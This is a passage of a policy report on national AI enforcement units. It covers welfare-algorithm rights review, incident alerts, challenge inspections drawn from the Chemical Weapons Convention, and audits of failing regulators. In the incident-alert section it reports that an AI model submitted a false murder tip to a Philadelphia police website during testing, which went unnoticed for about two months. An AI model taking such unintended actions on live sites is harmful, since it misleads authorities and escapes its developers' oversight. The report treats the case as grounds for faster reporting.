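In a similar case, civil rights groups and a trade union federation challenged the Dutch law behind SyRI, a government system that linked tax, benefit, housing and other records to identify people for fraud investigations. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

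The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight welfare fraud. But the government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so the court could not verify how SyRI worked. The government also did not automatically tell people that the system had processed their data. The court noted a risk of discrimination, because the authorities had used the system in poorer neighbourhoods. It concluded that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting privacy. The government did not appeal.

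The claimants did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged a particular person. A national unit can likewise count missing evidence against the agency that should have it. The ruling is from a first-instance court, so courts elsewhere need not follow it, but it shows that a unit can act under existing human rights law without waiting until 2027 or 2030 for the AI Act.

### One unit or two

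In the sample organisation, one unit looks for hidden chips and also reviews welfare models. The main argument for combining these jobs is that experts are scarce. An engineer who can read a training log can also check a fraud model's error rates, and a small country may not be able to hire two such teams. Each job can also help with the other. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips may find an undeclared surveillance system, and rights specialists inside the unit can object before its own searches go too far.

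The main argument against combining treaty enforcement and human rights review in one unit is that they depend on the trust of different people. Enforcing a compute limit requires intelligence services to share their secrets. Reviewing an AI system used in welfare or migration requires vulnerable people to come forward, and an immigrant who fears deportation is unlikely to complain to an office that works with those services. A combined unit might also hesitate to criticise the police's use of AI, because it would rely on the police to force entry.

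Urgent enforcement work could also crowd out human rights reviews. A hidden computing cluster might finish a banned training run within weeks, so a director would have good reason to move staff to that case. Welfare claimants who can't pay their rent need help just as urgently, but their case looks less like an emergency. A unit that handles secret files every day may be too willing to accept an agency's claim that national security exempts its system from review.

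Practical experience is too limited to settle the question. Italy gave market surveillance under the AI Act to its cybersecurity agency, which is close to a combined mandate, but the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Article 77 of the Act keeps rights bodies separate and requires them to work through another authority, which EDRi fears will cause delays.

The best compromise seems to be for the unit's divisions to share engineers and laboratories but make decisions separately. The rights division should be able to open a case without the director's approval, and the director shouldn't be able to spend its budget on chip inspections. Equality bodies should keep their own right to demand documents. The data protection authority should review any AI tools that the unit uses to find suspects. In a country with weak courts and powerful security services, two fully separate bodies would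 be safer, even if each had fewer experts.

### When review becomes paperwork

Critics of rights assessments disagree about what is wrong with them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act over-regulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. EDRi thinks the same changes went too far. It fears that organisations will use their data protection assessment as a reason to skip all or part of the rights assessment. In its view, most organisations focus on data security in their data protection assessments, although automation can harm people without using personal data.

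Both complaints can be true of the same form, which may take weeks to fill in and still protect nobody. An official can safely use a cross-reference to avoid describing the same database twice, but it does damage when it replaces analysis that nobody has done. In the welfare case, a data protection assessment might show that the agency stores its records securely without mentioning the 4,950 false alarms.

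There is little evidence on whether assessments work. Article 27 has no results because it does not apply yet, and HUDERIA is too new and incomplete for a proper evaluation. Catalonia's data protection authority has tested a rights assessment model on several real systems, which shows that organisations can use it but not that it prevents harm.

Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and corrected an early version that was biased against people without Dutch nationality. In a live trial in 2023, the corrected model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it did no better than caseworkers, so the city abandoned it. Amsterdam's checks worked because officials were willing to drop the model and had tested it on real applications, which revealed a new bias that an assessment on paper would have missed.

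A national unit can look for signs that assessments have become a formality:

- Agencies sign the contract for a system before they start the assessment.
- Different agencies submit nearly identical text, often from the supplier's brochure.
- The section on discrimination only refers to the data protection assessment.
- The agency consulted nobody from the groups affected, or can't name anything it changed as a result.
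- The model has changed since the last assessment, but the assessment has not.
- After two years, no assessment has led any agency to alter, delay or drop a system.

Human review can also become a formality, and the unit can use the welfare figures to check for this. Only 800 of the 5,750 flagged people are fraudulent, so careful caseworkers should clear about 86% of those flagged. If they confirm half, or 2,875 people, at least 2,075 of those people are honest. The caseworkers may be trusting the model too much or have only five minutes for each file. The unit should take a random sample of confirmed cases and have independent staff decide them again without seeing the model's result.

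## Reporting to the global body and receiving its inspectors

The unit in the welfare case could stop the wrongful flags without telling anyone abroad. But each state accepts a limit on training compute only if it can see that the others comply. National units and a global body can exchange information about compliance through six channels. No AI treaty in force uses these channels yet, so the table shows the nearest existing or pending rule for each.

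| Channel | Nearest rule | Who starts it | What they send | By when | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic report | Framework Convention, not yet in force | State | How it applies the treaty | Two years after joining, then periodically | Conference of the Parties |
| Declaration | Chemical Weapons Convention | State | Last year's activity at chemical plants | 90 days after the year ends | OPCW, and other members in confidence |
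| Routine inspection | Chemical Weapons Convention | OPCW | Notice naming the plant | 48 or 120 hours before arrival, depending on the chemicals | Inspected state and OPCW staff |
| Challenge inspection | Chemical Weapons Convention | Another member state | A suspicion and the evidence for it | 12 hours before arrival | All members see the final report |
| Incident alert | EU AI Act | Company | What happened and which system was involved | 2 to 15 days after learning of it | National authority, then the European Commission |
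| Request for help | Both conventions | National unit | A question or a request for evidence | No deadline | The two units |

The lack of a deadline for answering requests for help would be a serious gap in a compute treaty. In the chip example, the unit still needs confirmation from abroad that 2,000 exported H100-equivalents arrived. That many chips could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks. A treaty should require an answer within 48 hours and require that a copy of each request go to the global body, so that the body notices when a unit doesn't reply.

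### The Framework Convention's report

Under Article 24 of the Framework Convention, each party must report what it has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and private actors. The Conference of the Parties decides the format of these reports. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within 12 months of the treaty's entry into force. If the treaty entered into force on 1 May 2027, the rules would be due by 1 May 2028 and the founding parties' first reports would be due a year later. A single party that kept objecting could delay the rules or insist on a vague format.

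The conference has no fixed calendar of meetings. It can examine the effects of states' declarations, so it could ask Ukraine which "other measures" it has chosen for private companies. It can also take expert advice and work with non-governmental organisations. Its interpretations of the treaty are not binding, although parties should consider them in good faith. It helps settle a dispute only if both sides agree. A government therefore risks little more than embarrassment if it sends an evasive report.

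The national unit will probably write most of the report. It could truthfully state that the benefits agency completed an impact assessment without telling other governments about the 4,950 honest people the model flagged. The conference should ask for numbers, such as how many complaints the unit received, how many systems it reviewed and how many it ordered agencies to change or drop. It should also invite civil society groups to comment on each report, since they may know about cases the government left out.

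### What a report can't show

A report contains only what a government knows and is willing to disclose. Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, shows how much a report can omit. The OPCW has verified the destruction of all 27 chemical weapons production facilities that Syria declared (OPCW, 2026). The Syrian National Authority also had to submit a monthly report to the OPCW. Its report of 24 April 2026 covered the previous month, and the next had not arrived when the OPCW wrote its own report.

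These reports contained little information about weapons that Syria had never declared. After the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new authorities helped inspectors search other places. In May 2026, the OPCW announced that its team had found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria amended its original declaration on 15 June. Two weeks later, 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised were still unresolved, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group.

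A chip register has the same weakness, because all 58,400 chips in the invented country's count could be where the unit says they are while a secret cluster runs on unregistered chips. The global body needs other sources, such as manufacturers' sales records, whistleblowers and other members' intelligence, and a way to follow up on what it learns from them.

The Syrian case also shows how a national unit should handle undeclared items. Before a visit to a military base in January 2026, the OPCW (2026) advised the Syrian National Authority to safeguard the undeclared items where they were. An AI unit that discovers a hidden cluster should photograph the racks, record the serial numbers and copy the logs before seizing it. Otherwise, the global body will have only the unit's account of what was there.

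### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The time limits in the table come from *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, Part X of the convention's Verification Annex. Hour 0 is when the inspectors reach the point of entry, usually an airport.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
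| Request | The requesting state describes the suspected breach, its evidence and the type of site. The OPCW's Director-General confirms receipt within an hour |
| Up to 12 hours after the request | The Executive Council can stop the inspection |
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General tells the inspected state which site it is |
| Hour 0 | The team arrives and presents its mandate |
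| By hour 12 | The inspected state starts to record vehicles leaving the site |
| By hour 24 | The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| By hour 36 | The team reaches the perimeter and starts to monitor the exits itself |
| By hour 108 | The team gets access to the site |
| Up to 84 hours after access | The team inspects, for longer only if the state agrees |
| 72 hours after the team's return | Preliminary report to both states and the council |
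| 20 days after the inspection | Draft final report to the inspected state |
| 30 days after the inspection | Final report, which then goes to all members |

The council can veto an inspection request only if it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. A veto requires the votes of three quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, and neither of the two states involved can take part. If the council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead.

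The inspected state can propose a wider perimeter, but it must contain the whole of the requested one. The two sides can argue at the site for up to 72 hours, after which the state's version becomes final. In the meantime, inspectors can take air, soil and wipe samples in a band up to 50 metres wide around the outside. At many declared sites, the team reaches the perimeter within 24 hours and gets access after a briefing of at most three hours.

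Under **managed access**, the state can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers inside the site. It can restrict sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present and let inspectors enter only some of the buildings, chosen by them at random. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors. It can also rely on its constitutional rules about searches and take measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a breach. If it hides an object or room, it must make every reasonable effort to show inspectors in another way that what it hid is unrelated to the suspected breach.

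The inspected state can ask the OPCW to remove confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons from the final inspection report, but the OPCW decides whether to remove it. The report must describe how much access the inspectors received, so all members learn whether the state was obstructive. The council then considers whether the state broke the treaty and whether the state that requested the inspection abused its right to do so.

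A government can have up to five days to let inspectors in after learning which site they want to see. That is too long for AI, though it may be acceptable for chemicals, which leave traces in soil and drains. For the first 24 hours after the notice, nobody has to record what leaves the site. Even after that, inspectors may not search people or private cars leaving it. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so an employee could carry it out in a pocket. The operator could also send it abroad over the internet.

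### A procedure that nobody has used

No state requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members instead asked for missions designed for particular cases, including in Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

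A state may hesitate to request a challenge inspection because it must hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy. It also looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and it may have to pay some of the costs if the council decides that the request was abusive. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that after the attack in Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection instead of bombing Syrian sites. An inspection would have given every member the same findings, but the Syrian government could have used the days before access to clean up.

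States can also ask questions first. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* (Article IX), a state can put a concern to another through the Executive Council, which must forward it within 24 hours. The other state then has 10 days to answer. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom sent Russia such a request on 5 March 2026, and Russia replied on 13 March. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows that France followed up on 4 May, 60 days after the request. If a concern is unresolved after 60 days, a state can ask for a special session of all the members. On the slower assumptions in the chip example, a banned training run using the 600 missing chips would take 48 days, so it could finish before a state could ask for that session.

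Many countries are also not ready to receive inspectors. As of 31 May 2025, 51 of the OPCW's 193 members had not designated a point of entry, and 107 had given it no information about radio frequencies for its teams. Another 20 had provided no usable visa information. Each of these omissions could delay an urgent inspection. A new AI unit should settle visas, airports, flight clearances and communications in its first months, before relations with any other member deteriorate.

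It is hard to tell whether the unused procedure has deterred anyone. Some American officials and analysts have worried that it will lose credibility if nobody invokes it. An AI treaty could reduce that risk by providing for a few practice inspections each year, so that a real request would be less of a diplomatic shock.

### What the draft AI treaties keep and change

The AI treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It website and the coalition draft by Scher and colleagues, both from 2025, borrow challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

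| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Website draft | Coalition draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Goes ahead unless three quarters of the council object | Majority of the council must approve | Council must approve by consensus |
| Inspectors | Director-General chooses them, with no nationals of either state | Both states must approve the team | Both states must approve the team |
| Access | Up to 108 hours after arrival | Within 24 hours of the council's call | Within 24 hours of the council's call |
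| Searches at the exits | Vehicles, except private cars | People and vehicles | People and vehicles |
| Yearly limit per country | None | 20, unless the council changes it | 20, unless the council changes it |
| Time to answer a concern | 10 days | 5 days | 5 days |

The faster access and the searches of people fix the worst problems for AI. To meet a 24-hour limit, the global body would need to base inspectors in several regions. The website draft suggests that teams should be able to get from an airport with scheduled international flights to any large cluster within 12 hours.

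Both drafts have weaker decision rules than the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead if the council does nothing, but under the drafts the council must approve it first. The website draft requires a majority, and the coalition draft lets a single objection block the inspection. Both states must also approve the inspection team, which could cause further delay. Under the drafts, the global body would keep lists of acceptable inspectors, but the drafts should also let the Director-General choose from the list if the inspected state rejects everyone.

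A five-day deadline for an answer may still be too long, because the 600 missing chips could perform 10^23 FLOP, the drafts' lower limit for further training of existing models, in 4.8 days, or in about two days on the faster assumptions. A state with good evidence should therefore ask its question and request the inspection at the same time.

### Escorting inspectors through a data centre

Officials from the national unit would normally accompany foreign inspectors. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention tells its escort officers to protect a plant's confidential information and to clear up doubts that arise during the inspection. These duties conflict when a doubt is about something confidential, which would happen often in a data centre.

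The most valuable secret at an inspected site is usually the model's weights, or parameters. Anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. Inspectors rarely need to see them. To check whether a finished model is the one the developer declared, inspectors can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the model file changes, and compare it with the hash in the declaration. They should leave phones and storage devices at the door. If they don't trust the site's computers, they can bring two identical measuring devices and let the host choose one to take apart and examine. They then use the other to take the measurements and leave it in the building afterwards.

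The If Anyone Builds It draft requires more for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The state would have to give the global body's staff supervised access to the training data, with a log of what they viewed and protection against copying, and hand over saved copies of the model on request, including the finished version. Developers will object strongly. The risk from a leak is smaller than it sounds because models in this range are far behind the best ones, but a leaked medical model could still ruin a small company.

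Customer data need different treatment, because a cloud company's data centre may hold hospital records and bank accounts that have nothing to do with the treaty. The escort can have staff log off the screens and give inspectors a list of the chip-hours each customer used, with code numbers in place of names. If one customer used about 700,000 chip-hours, roughly what a banned run needs, the inspectors can ask the unit to identify only that customer.

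Military and intelligence computing is the hardest to monitor. Scher and colleagues expect some agencies will want no monitoring at all. Their draft allows lighter monitoring at sensitive sites, although they admit other states may consider this unfair. The state could let inspectors examine randomly chosen racks. If a secret training run used 10 of a hall's 100 racks, inspectors who examined 20 would have about a 90% chance of picking at least one of those 10. They would still need a way to recognise the run without reading classified data.

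One option is to restrict the cables between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of chips, for example 128 per group, with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still run models that answer questions in text, but they could not efficiently join other groups for a large training run. Inspectors would check the cables and measure the amount of traffic, not its content. However, 128 chips training by themselves could still reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months.

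The coalition draft's technical body shares everything with the United States and China, so a Japanese or French unit would have to assume that both governments will read whatever it shows the inspectors. To encourage other members to be open, an AI treaty should at least limit what the two leading powers may do with the information. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on confidentiality is as binding as its main articles. A similar annex in an AI treaty would make a leak a breach of the treaty.

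### Incident alerts

Inspectors look for breaches that someone may be hiding. When an AI system causes harm by accident, the company usually learns of it first, so the law has to require the company to report it to the authorities.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act does this for high-risk AI systems. The provider must report a serious incident to the national authority immediately once it has established a probable link to its system. The latest permitted date depends on the harm:

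| Incident | Latest report after the provider learns of it |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and add details later. The national authority must notify the European Commission immediately. Because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, these deadlines will have little effect before December 2027. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents without undue delay, and the EU's voluntary code of practice gives them between 2 and 15 days. The code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, a deadline that would probably apply to a case like the break-in at Hugging Face.

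The Paris Declaration sets no deadlines. In the text from the Government of the Netherlands, signatories commit to sharing information and giving early warning, and they call rapid alert systems essential, but they only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents. The Declaration covers more kinds of event than the AI Act because it includes "AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm, even if nobody has been hurt yet. It also covers alerts between governments and between companies.

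A case from July 2026 shows why both approaches are incomplete. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, which the police called unacceptable. The company made the case public in October, along with other unintended actions by its models on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

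The AI Act's deadlines would probably not have helped, even in Europe, because the tip caused no serious harm. They also run only from when the provider learns of the incident. If Anthropic needed most of the two months to notice the tip, a 15-day deadline would have saved little time. The Paris Declaration's wording fits the case better, but signatories can take as long as they like.

A national unit could close both gaps by requiring developers to check the logs within three days of any test with live internet access, and to report what they find within two more days. Under that rule, the police would have known within five days of the test and could have warned the detectives on the case before anyone acted on a false lead.

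Units also need a common scale, so that an alert from one country means the same in another. Nuclear regulators have had one since 1990, which rates events from 0 to 7. For AI, three classes might be enough at first:

| Class | Example | Developer tells its unit | Unit tells the global body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading | AI agents are breaking into outside computers | Within 6 hours | Within 24 hours |
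| Contained | The harm has stopped, but people suffered losses | Within 2 days | Within 5 days |
| Near miss | A false police tip that nobody acted on | Within 2 days | In a monthly summary |

The global body should immediately warn the units of all affected countries about a spreading incident, leaving out technical details that could help an attacker. Near misses can be reported later, but they should still be reported because ten similar ones at different companies may reveal a common fault that no single company would recognise.

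### The network of AI institutes

Government testing bodies already cooperate on technical work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Several member institutes have jointly tested the same models, including in different languages and as agents that use software tools. By comparing the results, they learn how much a score depends on translation, settings or the person who marks the answers.

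Small differences in test method can lead countries to treat the same model differently. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 20% of attempts. An institute that allows one attempt will report a 20% success rate, while one that allows ten independent attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds will report 89%. If a treaty required extra safeguards above 50%, only the second institute's country would apply them, although neither institute had made a mistake.

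The Paris Declaration mentions the network as a way to make methods and results more comparable. Its signatories also agree to create a public repository, which could include test protocols and stress test results. This would help national units in small countries, which could reuse a good test instead of inventing one.

The network has no enforcement role. It can't decide that a state has broken a treaty or make a developer hand over a model, and some members, such as the British institute, have no such powers at home either. This probably makes cooperation easier, because an institute can share an embarrassing result without starting a legal case. A treaty should leave the network without enforcement powers and let national units use its methods.

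If test results could lead to sanctions, the global body would need to know which laboratories are reliable. The OPCW updates its list of laboratories for analysing samples after each round of proficiency tests. The global body for AI could do the same by giving each laboratory a model with a hidden weakness that the body already knows about, and listing only the laboratories that find it.

### Reporting the missing chips

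If the country with 600 missing chips had joined a treaty based on the website draft, its unit could wait weeks to report the loss without breaking the rules, because the draft does not require a report before the next 90-day update of the chip register. Nuclear safeguards require a state to send a special report without delay if it may have lost more than an agreed amount of material. The implementing law should require the same for chips.

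The unit sends its first notice the day after the count. The notice lists the missing chips' serial numbers, their last recorded location, the date of the previous count and what inspectors are doing. It leaves out theories about who took them.

| Day | National unit | Global body |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reports 600 chips missing | Asks other members to watch for the serial numbers |
| 3 | Confirms the number after a second count | Updates its records |
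| 8 | Applies for search warrants | Receives a weekly update |
| 10 | Reports the owner's claim that a recycling company shredded the chips, and proposes to write them off | Starts to check the claim |
| 11 | Receives notice of the disagreement | Refuses the write-off and asks the council for a challenge inspection |
| 13 | Escorts the inspectors | Inspects the recycler's warehouse |

The global body has two reasons to disagree on day 11. The owner has only an invoice from the recycler, not the destruction certificate that the draft requires. An electrician has also used the body's confidential channel to report a new power line at the recycler's warehouse that could power 600 chips.

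The draft would give the unit 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to answer it. If the global body waited for the answer, the inspectors would enter on about day 18. On the faster assumptions, 600 chips could complete a banned training run in only 19 days, and the chips may have disappeared well before inspectors count them. Asking for the inspection at once would save five days.

The global body could save even more time by telling the unit about the power line, because the unit could get an urgent warrant and enter the same day. But if somebody in the unit were helping the owner, that person could warn the owner in time to empty the warehouse. Here the unit reported the loss promptly, which is a good reason to trust it. The global body should still keep the electrician's name to itself.

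On day 13 the inspectors find 380 of the chips running in the warehouse, next to a container of shredded circuit boards with unreadable serial numbers. The unit orders an immediate pause, secures the logs and takes control of any copies of a model.

The unit concludes that the other 220 chips are in the container and wants to close the account. The global body refuses, because the boards could have come from other chips. Neither can prove its case, so the inspection report should give both figures and the evidence for each. The unit can ask the Executive Council to decide. Until the Council decides, the unit has to keep the 220 chips on its missing list and continue to search. If the chips still exist, someone could use them to finish a banned run in about 130 days, or 53 days on the faster assumptions.

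## Detecting and correcting a national unit that fails

In the chip example, the unit reported the 600 missing chips the day after its count. Some units would never count the chips, and others would know where the missing ones were and not report it. The global body has to work out which failure it faces, because the remedy for one can make another worse.

### Four kinds of failure

| Failure | Signs | Remedy |
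|---|---|---|
| The state never set up the unit | No implementing law, named head or budget, and no answer to letters | A model law, help with drafting and a deadline |
| The unit lacks capacity | Vacant posts, late declarations and slow cases against every company | Training, money or a shared regional unit |
| A company or ministry has captured the unit | Competent work in general, but cases against one company stall | Legal guarantees of independence, outside audits and publicity |
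| The state uses the unit to hide a breach | Tidy accounts that conflict with sales records, power data or whistleblowers | A challenge inspection, then measures against the state |

Training helps a weak unit, but it would teach officials who are hiding a computing cluster what inspectors look for. A ban on chip sales might persuade a government to stop protecting a favoured company. A government that can't pay its inspectors would lose income under the same ban and still be unable to pay them.

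Weakness and capture can look the same from abroad, because both cause delays. The global body can tell them apart by comparing how the unit treats different companies. A unit that takes 150 days on every case probably needs more staff. If a unit takes 40 days on cases against foreign companies and 300 on those against the largest domestic one, a shortage of staff doesn't explain the difference.

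Deliberate concealment is harder to detect, because a state that is cheating controls its unit's reports, and only outside records can contradict them.

### Laws that states never passed

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force long enough to show how quickly states pass implementing laws. The OPCW checks whether each member has seven basic measures, including prohibitions, penalties and National Authority. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) gives the position on 31 July 2025:

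| Region | Members | All basic measures | Some | No reported law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 52 | 25 | 11 | 16 |
| Asia | 56 | 38 | 11 | 7 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 18 | 11 | 4 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 26 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 193 | 130 | 36 | 27 |

All but one of the OPCW's members have a National Authority, so at least 26 of these authorities, including Syria's, have no reported law supporting them. The number of states with all the basic measures rose by only two in a year, according to OPCW figures. At that rate, the other 63 would need more than 30 years to adopt them all.

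The true situation may be worse, because states report on themselves. In 2025, 136 states answered the OPCW's request for an update, and the OPCW generally left the other states' entries unchanged. Some states reported less complete laws than in earlier years, partly because of poor record-keeping.

Of the 27 states without a reported law, 25 have told the OPCW about a draft, but some drafts have been stuck for years. Drafts stall when governments have more urgent business or an election replaces the ministers who understood the bill. The OPCW reviews drafts and pairs experienced authorities with new ones. It also invited four senior decision makers from one country to learn why the law mattered. That may be a better use of money than writing another model law.

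Countries are also slow to update their laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention's list of the most dangerous chemicals changed in June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm that the change had taken effect in only 82 of the 193 members. If an AI treaty lowered its compute threshold every two years, many units would still be enforcing an outdated threshold.

Kenya backed the Call for Control of frontier AI and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration, yet both are among the 27. This doesn't prove that either would neglect an AI treaty, but a signature is a poor guide to whether a law will follow. Wealthy states can also be late, as most EU states were in naming their AI Act authorities.

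### How ICAO audits aviation regulators

ICAO sends auditors to see whether a state's aviation authority does its job. In the audits from 2022 to 2024, they used a set of 790 questions, each about one of eight parts of oversight, from the aviation law to the correction of safety problems. The score is simple:

effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

An unsatisfactory answer stays on the record until the state fixes every deficiency behind it and ICAO verifies the evidence. ICAO can check a new regulation from its headquarters, but it has to visit the country to see whether anyone enforces it.

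ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* puts the average score at 68.67% at the end of 2024, up from 62.47% ten years earlier. The average for 2025 was 69%, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. The scores for five of the eight parts show where states fall short:

| Part of oversight | World, 2014 | World, 2024 | Western and Central Africa, 2024 |
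|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Qualified staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% | 58.4% |
| Continuing surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% | 48.5% |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% | 35.7% |

States seem to find it easier to train inspectors than to act on their findings. Worldwide, the score for qualified staff rose by almost 15 points in ten years, while the score for resolving problems rose by two. Western and Central Africa scored above the world average on law but more than 20 points below it on resolving problems.

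An audit can lead to rapid improvement. Nigeria scored 70.12% in 2023 and 91.45% after a follow-up mission in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. But of the repeat audits in the past decade, 50 produced a higher score and 39 a lower one. The number of fatal accidents has fallen since the programme began in 1999, but better aircraft also contributed, and nobody knows how much of the fall is due to audits.

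The programme also has trouble keeping up. In 2025 its auditors identified 2,862 deficiencies and closed 985, and seven activities were postponed, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026). By the end of 2024, six members had never been audited: Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen. A good score can be many years old, and ICAO's new head of monitoring wants to explore a time limit on results.

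Anyone can compare countries in the online viewer on ICAO's *USOAP Results* page. A global body for AI should also publish its audit scores, each with the date of the audit.

### Rating laws and results separately

A single audit score can hide weak enforcement. Suppose an audit of an AI unit has 60 questions about laws, staff and procedures, and 40 about enforcement. A unit that satisfies 58 of the 60 and only 10 of the 40 scores 68%, about the world average for aviation audits.

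The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, avoids this by giving two sets of marks. Its standards are not a treaty, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them. In a mutual evaluation, experts from other countries assess one country. According to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* page, the FATF's president appoints these experts and the assessed country has no say. This is stricter than the draft AI treaties, which let the inspected state reject inspectors.

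The assessors spend about four months comparing the country's laws with the FATF's 40 recommendations. They rate the country as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant with each one, as FinIntegrity explains. They then visit the country and rate 11 results, such as whether the authorities convict money launderers and confiscate their profits.

The FATF gives countries much higher marks for their laws than for their results. A FATF study published in 2022 found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012, but only 21% were effective, according to CoinGeek. The 21% figure is old, and a newer one might be higher. Compliance on paper now exceeds 75% in all major areas, according to the FATF annual report cited in Nyman Gibson Miralis' *About the FATF*. The FATF has responded to the gap by giving more weight to results in its new round of evaluations,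 which began with Belgium and Malaysia (FATF, 2025).

Powerful countries undergo the same procedure. Assessors visited the United States in March 2026, according to FATF (2026). Holding powerful countries to the same procedure is more important for an AI treaty than for most treaties, because the national units that matter most are in the countries with the most chips.

The gap implies that three quarters of an AI treaty's members could pass good laws while only a fifth of them had working enforcement. The global body should therefore never accept a statute as proof of compliance. Assessors should ask for evidence of a licence the unit refused, a fine a company paid and a hidden cluster inspectors found. A small country with no large data centre may have none of these, so its unit could run an exercise instead.

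### Public lists and who pays for them

The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. A country on the "grey list" has committed to an action plan with deadlines, according to FATF (2026). The FATF asks other countries to take protective measures against those on the "black list", which are Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. It calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only for stricter checks on business with Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

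The FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from its grey list on 30 October 2026, according to The Star's *Vietnam remains on FATF 'grey list' of increased monitoring for financial crimes* (2026). Vietnam stayed on the list, and the FATF warned that it will consider further steps if the country makes no tangible progress by the next meeting, according to the Finnish regulator FIN-FSA's page *International cooperation*.

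The lists have force because banks and national laws treat listed countries differently. In a 2019 study, the political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were more likely than others to make terrorist financing a crime. But her study measured whether countries passed a law, and the FATF's own ratings show that a law can change little. There is less evidence that listing improves results.

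Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP, or about $1.5 billion for a country with a GDP of $20 billion. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki had found a smaller effect in 2016, a fall of up to 10% in the number of international payments that listed countries received. These estimates are uncertain because countries are often listed when their economies are already in trouble. Even so, a poor country could lose far more from a listing than it would have spent on a competent regulator.

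The FATF and individual governments have tried to reduce this damage. Since October 2024, the FATF has given priority to rich countries and those with large financial sectors when choosing which countries to review for listing, and has given the poorest countries more time to improve. Since 30 June 2026, British businesses have had to make automatic extra checks only on customers and transactions linked to black-listed countries, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). They must still make extra checks on others where the risk is high.

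An AI treaty could adopt the same approach by listing only states with more than a set number of advanced chips. A state with 50,000 chips and no inspectors can afford to hire some, and a listing might make its government do so, while a state with only 200 chips and no inspectors needs help.

### How Iraq deceived the inspectors

Audits and lists depend on a government wanting to comply or at least to look respectable. Iraq appeared to comply while it was trying to build a nuclear bomb. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. Most of the declared material was reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, which inspectors visited about twice a year. They checked the fuel in November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and found nothing missing.

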